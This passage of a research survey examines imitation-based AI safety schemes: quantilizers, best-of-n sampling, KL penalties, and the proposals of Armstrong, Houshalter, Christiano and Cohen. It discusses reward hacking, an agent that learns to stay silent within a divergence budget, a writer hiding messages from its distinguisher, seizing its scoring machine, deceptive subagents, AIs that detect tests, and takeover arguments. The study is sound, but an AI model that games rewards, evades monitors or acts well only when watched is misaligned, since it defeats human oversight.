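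Armstrong's AI sends only one message per run, so it avoids the problem until its owners run it again for more advice. The limit would then have to cover all of the runs together.

### Language models and the best of n

In 2015, a trusted distribution of human messages was hypothetical. A language model trained on human writing now provides a rough one, and developers commonly improve on that distribution while trying to stay close to it.

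The simplest method is best-of-$n$ sampling: draw $n$ answers from the base model, score them, and keep the best. An answer with base probability $\pi$ can win only if it is drawn, which happens with probability $1-(1-\pi)^n$, an expression that *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses in its bounds. This probability is at most $n\pi$, so best-of-$n$ has the same cap as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes two drawbacks of building a quantilizer this way. Drawing $n$ samples gives only about $\log_2 n$ bits of selection, and stronger selection makes it more likely that the winning answer comes from the model imitating something other than a good human, such as a deceptive AI posing as one. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't start from human behaviour, not safer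 than the model they sample from.

The returns from drawing more samples diminish quickly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, even a perfect judge picking the best of $N$ gains at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations on average. Going from a thousand samples to a million raises that limit from 3.7 to 5.3, while the cap on risk grows a thousandfold.

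Real judges make mistakes, and more samples give them more chances to choose an answer they overrate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss compared with the best policy grows with the square root of $N$, the number of samples. The winning answer can still look excellent because, as *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes, the same faulty judge rates it above a fresh sample $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is 99.9% for a thousand samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the "hacking threshold", the point past which further selection makes the true result worse. It also studies softer selection rules that don't always take the top answer.

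The other common method is to train the model on a reward and subtract a penalty for its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. The divergence of a policy $\pi$ from a base $\beta$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_m \pi(m)\ln\frac{\pi(m)}{\beta(m)}$$

It measures, in units called nats, how much evidence an observer would expect to get that an output came from the trained model and not the base, so it is closely related to Armstrong's undetectability. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), best-of-$n$ keeps it below $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for a thousand samples. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the two methods produce nearly the same distribution for long outputs if $n$ grows exponentially with length.

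In general, though, a limit on divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's cap, because it limits an average. A quantilizer with $q = 1/1000$ can have a divergence of up to 6.9 nats, and it raises the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in a thousand. A policy constrained only to stay below 6.9 nats could cause the same disaster about 55% of the time. It would do so only if the reward favoured the disaster strongly enough, so the risk depends heavily on the size of the errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones aren't rare enough, a policy under a KL penalty can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors the penalty works, and the reward models they measured looked light-tailed.

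Two recent theoretical papers support limiting optimisation. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider an agent whose values agree with human values on all but a small share of possible states. In their finite model, if people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong state is enough to allow a catastrophic outcome, because a sufficiently powerful optimiser will seek it out. They cite this as a reason to build agents like quantilizers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about unlimited optimisation. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that, under a mild condition, some combination of proxy reward and KL penalty strength does better than the safe baseline, however little information the proxy carries about what people want.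 The result does not provide a way to find that combination.

### What a learned imitator fails to rule out

All of this assumes that the base model is about as unlikely as a human to produce harmful messages. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a learned imitator generally won't be. I think this is the most serious problem for a version of Armstrong's scheme that uses a language model in place of the human author.

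Part of the problem is the direction in which training measures closeness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that training a language model reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to something people write but hardly penalizes giving a little probability to something they never write. Suppose a human never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The imitator is still very close to the human by this measure. An agent that also takes the action 0.1% of the time matches the imitator exactly, but its divergence from the human, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human})$, is infinite.

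An agent under a KL limit can exploit this small probability. In the theoretical case that Cohen and colleagues analyse, the imitator's predictions combine every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on simpler ones. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will pursue the reward whatever the consequences. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis has at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. The data so far can't reduce that share, because both hypotheses have made the same predictions. An agent can wait for the event and then act as the second hypothesis predicts, using only about 20 bits of divergence.

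More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest unprecedented events happen and are no longer unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of this with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Its total divergence from the base model was capped at 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5 out of 1. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably.

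In both cases the agent used most of its budget early on, in switching to silence, and staying silent then used little more. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour with a base probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the base model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

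The experiment shows an agent finding inhuman behaviour within a fairly tight budget, though a silent teacher isn't a catastrophe and the experiment doesn't test the claim that dangerous, reward-maximising plans are simple. For Armstrong's scheme, this means that the $1/p$ factor multiplies the imitator's risk, not the human's. If a person would never write a certain disastrous but profitable message and the imitator writes it one time in 100,000, then at $p = 1/1000$ the AI may send it once in a hundred uses.

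"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Its imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true description of the human is in the set, any limit on an agent's KL divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the human. The quantilizer's cap also applies relative to the human, because the imitator never overstates the human's probability for any action. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and a human has to be available whenever it asks for help.

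## Imitating humans without the low-impact machinery

Houshalter thought Armstrong's scheme had one good idea and a lot of unnecessary machinery. The 2016 version in *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* drops the brain emulation and the forecast of what an observer would find in the world years later. It keeps the rule that an answer should look like the work of a person who solved the problem.

### Two AIs and a box

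One AI, the writer, produces the answer. The other is a distinguisher, which estimates the probability that a human wrote it.

1. The writer looks for an answer that it predicts has a better than even chance of being accepted. In this respect the writer is a satisficer.
2. It also does everything it can to make the answer look human to the distinguisher.
3. The distinguisher takes it as given that the answer is correct. Houshalter would train it only on correct human answers, so that solving a very hard problem doesn't count against the writer.

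The distinguisher doesn't have to examine every answer, as long as the writer acts as if it will. One commenter wanted to make the distinguisher a calculation inside the writer, because a writer that gets its score from a separate machine has a reason to seize control of that machine.

The design still needs a box that limits the writer's output to a text terminal or the distinguisher. Unlike Armstrong's penalty, Houshalter's test covers only the answer, so if the box leaks, nothing in the design discourages the writer from using the leak.

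The same method could control a robot, with the AI imitating a human operator. Since a robot could tamper with the AI's hardware, Houshalter would have the AI choose commands as if they were going to the distinguisher rather than to a real robot.

Houshalter compared the design to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images, for example, while another learns to tell them from real ones. Suppose the distinguisher sees successful human answers and the writer's answers equally often. Let $H_A(m)$ be the share of human successes that consist of message $m$, and $G(m)$ the probability that the writer sends it. The best possible estimate that a human wrote $m$ is then

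$$D(m) = \frac{H_A(m)}{H_A(m)+G(m)}, \qquad H_A(m) = \frac{H(m)\,s(m)}{p}$$

where $s(m)$ is again the chance that $m$ works and $p$ is the base rate of success. If the writer sends a message more often than successful humans do, $D$ falls below one half. To keep $D$ at one half for every message, it has to match $H_A$ exactly.

A perfect match keeps the quantilizer's cap, because $H_A(m)$ is never more than $H(m)/p$. It also makes better use of uncertain advice than Armstrong's test does. In the earlier example, two equally likely messages work 20% and 80% of the time. An AI that left no evidence could only match the person's 50% success rate, while an AI that copies the person's successes sends the better message 80% of the time and succeeds 68% of the time.

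The cap depends on a distinguisher that keeps learning. Against a fixed one, the writer does best by sending the single most human-looking answer every time, even if people rarely write it. A commenter made the related point that the highest-scoring images from the GANs of 2016 weren't very natural.

Another commenter asked why the designers shouldn't just require answers that people would approve of, since an AI that can model human inventiveness can presumably also model human approval. Houshalter replied that the answer most likely to win approval might be full of lies and manipulation. Requiring the answer to look human is meant to exclude manipulation that no human could carry out.

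### Christiano's random draws

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had suggested a similar simplification in October 2015, in a comment on Armstrong's chatbot follow-up. The natural approach, he wrote, is to compare the AI's output with a human's. Armstrong compares whole universes, and Christiano could see only one reason for doing so, which was to stop the AI from affecting the world by some route other than its message. He wasn't optimistic about using this machinery to prevent side effects, but he proposed a more direct way to do it:

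| Case | Share of runs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | The AI never runs |
| B | 1% | The AI runs, and the operators shred its output |
| C | 1% | The AI and a human both write something, an evaluator sees the AI's output, and the operators shred both |
| D | 1% | The same as C, except that the evaluator sees the human's output |
| E | 96% | The operators use the AI's output |

One penalty depends on how well a hypothetical observer could tell A from B. No output survives in either case, so any difference must come from running the AI, which might have broken into a network or built a machine, for example. The other penalty depends on how well the evaluator can tell C from D. In both cases the AI runs and a human writes, so this penalty applies to anything in the AI's text that reveals that the AI wrote it.

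Each penalty is conditional on one of its two cases occurring, so those cases can be rare, like the blocked signal in Armstrong's design. The owners can use 96% of the runs, and a human has to write something in only 2% of them. Christiano pointed out that nobody has to put a human in a box or kill anyone, and that the questions don't have to be multiple choice.

The AI must not know which case it is in, or it could behave well in B, C and D and do as it liked in E. The operators can prevent this by choosing among those four cases only after the AI has finished. But in case E the output is still released, and neither penalty applies if it contains something harmful that the evaluator can't recognise. The scheme also has no test of success, so it produces advice of ordinary human quality.

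### Is the extra goal worth having?

Christiano also commented on Houshalter's post, calling the idea good but not new. He agreed that there was probably no realistic situation in which anyone would use the reduced-impact machinery instead. He said the design was "literally the same thing" as a GAN, apart from the requirement to solve the task.

He didn't think that requirement's benefits justified its drawbacks. The method won't give a good result on problems that people have almost no chance of solving, and for problems they can solve, the designers can train the AI on their successful attempts. According to a shorter comment under the post, the distinguisher already compares the writer with successful humans, so the writer has to succeed to pass, and a separate goal of succeeding adds no incentive. The separate goal can also do harm, because it rewards the writer for something other than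 being human-like.

Christiano's preferred way to get beyond human ability was bootstrapping, in which the AI imitates a person who has AI assistants. The assistants come from earlier rounds of the same training, so each round can start with a more capable team.

The problem he considered most important was that machines do things in inhuman ways, so training an AI to imitate a person doing a task may be harder than training it to do the task. A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly, but to pass as a person it would also have to learn how long people take and where they make mistakes. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers what happens when a system can't match a human exactly. The obvious fallback is to maximise a rater's score for how closely the system reproduces the human's behaviour, but this brings back some of the problems with maximisation that imitation was supposed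 to avoid.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* looks for a compromise between imitation and training on human approval. Approval suits a weak AI that is unlikely to fool its user, while imitation suits an AI strong enough to do it well. Real systems are likely to be very strong in some respects and weaker than humans in others. In the compromise, the human also adapts by doing the task in a way the AI can copy. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* notes that researchers already do something like this, since they concentrate on tasks that available systems can imitate.

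In a comment on Houshalter's post, Jessica Taylor raised a different problem, that the writer might hide a message in its output. Hiding a message takes much less computation than detecting one, so a distinguisher may miss it even with more computing power than the writer. Houshalter thought a hidden message was very unlikely to matter, because somebody would have to be looking for it, and suggested showing the answers only to a small group if the risk turned out to be serious. That would reduce the number of possible recipients, but it wouldn't help the distinguisher detect hidden messages.

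### What would a human never have written?

Houshalter explained the distinguisher's task with an analogy. Suppose we had to distinguish tools made by chimpanzees from tools made by humans posing as chimpanzees. We would immediately reject a steel spear. We would also reject a stone-tipped spear with a neatly tied cord, because chimpanzees don't tie knots. A stick with a slightly sharpened end would pass as a chimpanzee's.

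A commenter replied with a harder case. Suppose that a year earlier somebody had asked the writer for a program that could beat a professional Go player, and a day later it had submitted AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had recently done so. Whether the distinguisher would have judged AlphaGo to be within human ability depends on which humans it compares the writer with and how long they get. A team of people did build AlphaGo, but one person working alone for a week would almost certainly have failed.

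Houshalter made two suggestions for problems that people can't normally solve. One was to discard any solution that a human would have less than a 1% chance of inventing. The other was to imitate a human who has had a year to work on the problem, which could at least show how to make progress.

By 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove in decades of work. Suppose 3,000 person-years of effort had failed to settle a question. If each year had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of 3,000 failures would be less than one in a trillion. The failures would therefore suggest that the yearly chance was below 1%, so the 1% rule would discard the proof, and an AI imitating one mathematician for one year would almost never find it.

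But the proof might look perfectly human, and the distinguisher is supposed to ignore how hard the problem is, so it could accept a proof that the 1% rule would discard. "Human-plausible" can mean that a person might well have produced the answer, or only that the answer reads like a person's work once we know it is correct. The looser meaning allows superhuman results but gives up the protection, because the cap on risk is $1/p$ and $p$ is now close to zero. This may not matter much for a mathematical proof, since a computer can check it. Nobody can check investment advice or a plan for a country in the same way, and the owners need the cap most for those answers.

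The imitated human could have more time, but there are no records of anyone working on a problem for a thousand years. Even a year is difficult to imitate, because people learn as they work. In 2019, Michael Cohen, who later led the research on imitators in "RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do", proposed running human imitations. His list of possible tasks included learning new skills from a textbook, but he withdrew that task after a commenter pointed out that the imitation might run much faster than the people who supply its training data. Those people could perhaps review only its last hundred or so actions, so they couldn't show it how to use everything it had read.

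### Is an imitation of a human safe?

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen asks whether many fast imitations of people could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. He would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them text, images and video, and record what they typed. A program would learn to predict their keystrokes and then act by typing what it predicted.

In a version he described in the comments, the program calls in the real humans whenever it expects to learn more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ from their next action. If it gives a weight $w$ to the correct description of them, then

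$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

whenever it acts alone. The expected learning is a weighted average of how far each candidate description is from the program's overall prediction, and the correct description contributes at least $w$ times its own distance. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ nats and $w = 0.1$, the divergence is at most 0.01 nats. This still allows the imitator almost a 1% chance of doing something that no human would do, so over thousands of actions $\varepsilon$ would have to be much smaller.

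The main objection in the replies came from a commenter who argued that an accurate imitation of a human is much harder to build than a generally capable AI, so somebody could build a dangerous AI first. A capable AI can model people as roughly as its task allows, while a safe imitation has to get their values right and may waste effort on irrelevant quirks. Cohen replied that taking over the world requires a good model of human strategy, and he expected an AI that could predict people that well to need comparatively little extra training to take over. If so, a careful team with a modest lead could finish its imitations in time. The commenter thought an AI might find a way to kill everyone without understanding people so well.

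Others doubted that humans, or imitations of them, are safe in extreme situations. Cohen's imitations would monitor people, hack computers and manage other imitations, and a commenter asked whether the managers might develop ambitions of their own. Cohen answered by asking what the real humans would do if called in, and he didn't think well-adjusted people would end up killing everyone.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator of humans probably wouldn't take control of humanity and let everyone die, because it will probably imitate humans well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that did these things would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human on both counts.

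The part about extinction is weaker than the part about control, because nobody has data on what people do with total power. The part about control is convincing for one imitator doing one person's work, but less convincing for the vast, fast-running workforce that Cohen suggested in 2019, which would have powers no group of people has had.

Cohen and Hutter go on to answer six arguments that imitation is dangerous. Three of these involve a goal-directed part, or subagent, forming inside the imitator:

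- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. A subagent making those decisions might seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. They reply that its choices have only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to adopt a more complex picture in which they affect the Earth.
- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that an imitator able to simulate human planning must itself contain the ability to plan. They reply that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. If the simulated person plans to order parts by email, somebody still has to send the emails.
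- Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a subagent might behave well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training the subagent's only useful job is to approve the human-like output. "A rock could do that", so training should replace the subagent with something simpler.

The last reply is the least certain, and Cohen and Hutter present it as grounds for doubt rather than a "knockdown argument". It depends on how the network is built, and it gets more complicated if the subagent and the imitation share parameters.

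The other three arguments are about how the imitator explains its data. In Christiano's 2016 argument, one of the imitator's hypotheses is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data and will insert a well-timed "mistake" that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds, and it is simpler to suppose the data came directly from that range. In Gwern Branwen's 2022 argument, a language model comes to treat its own text as the story of an AI taking over. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can describe a takeover without knowing how to achieve one, so an imitation of the author wouldn't know either.

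David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve this goal" is simpler than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator may learn superhuman planning. He and Cohen had already discussed this under *Just Imitate Humans?*. Cohen said the data would immediately rule out superhuman planning, since the people in the house never try to take over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he suspected that neural networks learn in leaps. A network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter answer that training favours the explanation that best fits all of the data, so an advanced learner would correct the error. The designers would still have to keep the imitator from acting before then.

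### What would a perfect copy prove?

The idea that a machine is aligned if it behaves like a human predates this debate. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) calls a machine "behaviorally aligned" if it behaves indistinguishably from a human, and treats moral behaviour as a special case. A LessWrong post, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, attempted to prove the idea, and readers debated the proof in early 2025. The proof assumes that, for any human, some machine could imitate that person so well that no detector using up to $10^{30}$ computing operations could statistically distinguish their outputs over, say, a year of life.

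The proof replaces the people who run the world with their copies, one at a time, starting at the top. If replacing the US president changed how things turned out, the rest of the world would have detected the copy, contradicting the assumption. So a world run by copies should turn out the same as one run by people.

This argument has two gaps. First, the world is a more powerful detector than the assumption covers. At a common rough estimate of $10^{15}$ operations per second for a brain, eight billion people perform over $10^{32}$ operations in a year. A higher limit would fix that. Second, small differences can add up. If each copy raises the chance of a disaster by one in a million, too little for anyone to notice, a million copies could make a disaster almost certain.

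The commenters mostly discussed another problem, which was that a clever AI could recognise the test, behave like a human until it was over, and then follow its real goal. The commenter jimrandomh, who raised this objection, compared the situation to a bank that advertises a job on a forum for con artists and then tests the applicants for honesty. The post's author replied that such an AI would fail, because the copy has to match the human under all circumstances, including when nobody is looking. Another commenter asked what use the test was in that case.

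The definition is coherent, but the whole difficulty then lies in finding out whether a given machine meets it. The author expected this to be manageable, because the smallest model that fits a person's behaviour would not include extras such as a hidden goal. This argument is close to Cohen and Hutter's reply to Hubinger and has the same weakness, since real training doesn't necessarily find the smallest model.

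### Language models after reinforcement

Language models can already pass as human in conversation. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024) includes tests in which an AI is the judge, as in Houshalter's design. But judges would rate a perfect imitation as human exactly as often as they rate people human, so a distinguisher could learn to use GPT-4's higher rating to tell it apart from people.

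Passing as human and answering correctly are also separate abilities. Harvard D3, an institute that studies digital technology and AI, describes 72,191 Turing-like tests comparing 636 people with 37 AI models. A system could match human patterns while giving a wrong answer, or fail to pass as human even when its answer is correct.

Cohen and Hutter's case for safety covers only systems that do nothing but imitate. They want regulators to restrict reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Current language models combine both methods. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most advanced ones are all reinforcement learners held close to a purely predictive model. The silent teacher in their experiment showed how inhuman such a system can become while staying close to its base model, and the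 mathematical results of 2026 show that language models can now produce work that no human had managed. Both are reasons not to extend Cohen and Hutter's conclusion to a present-day language model just because its training began with human text.
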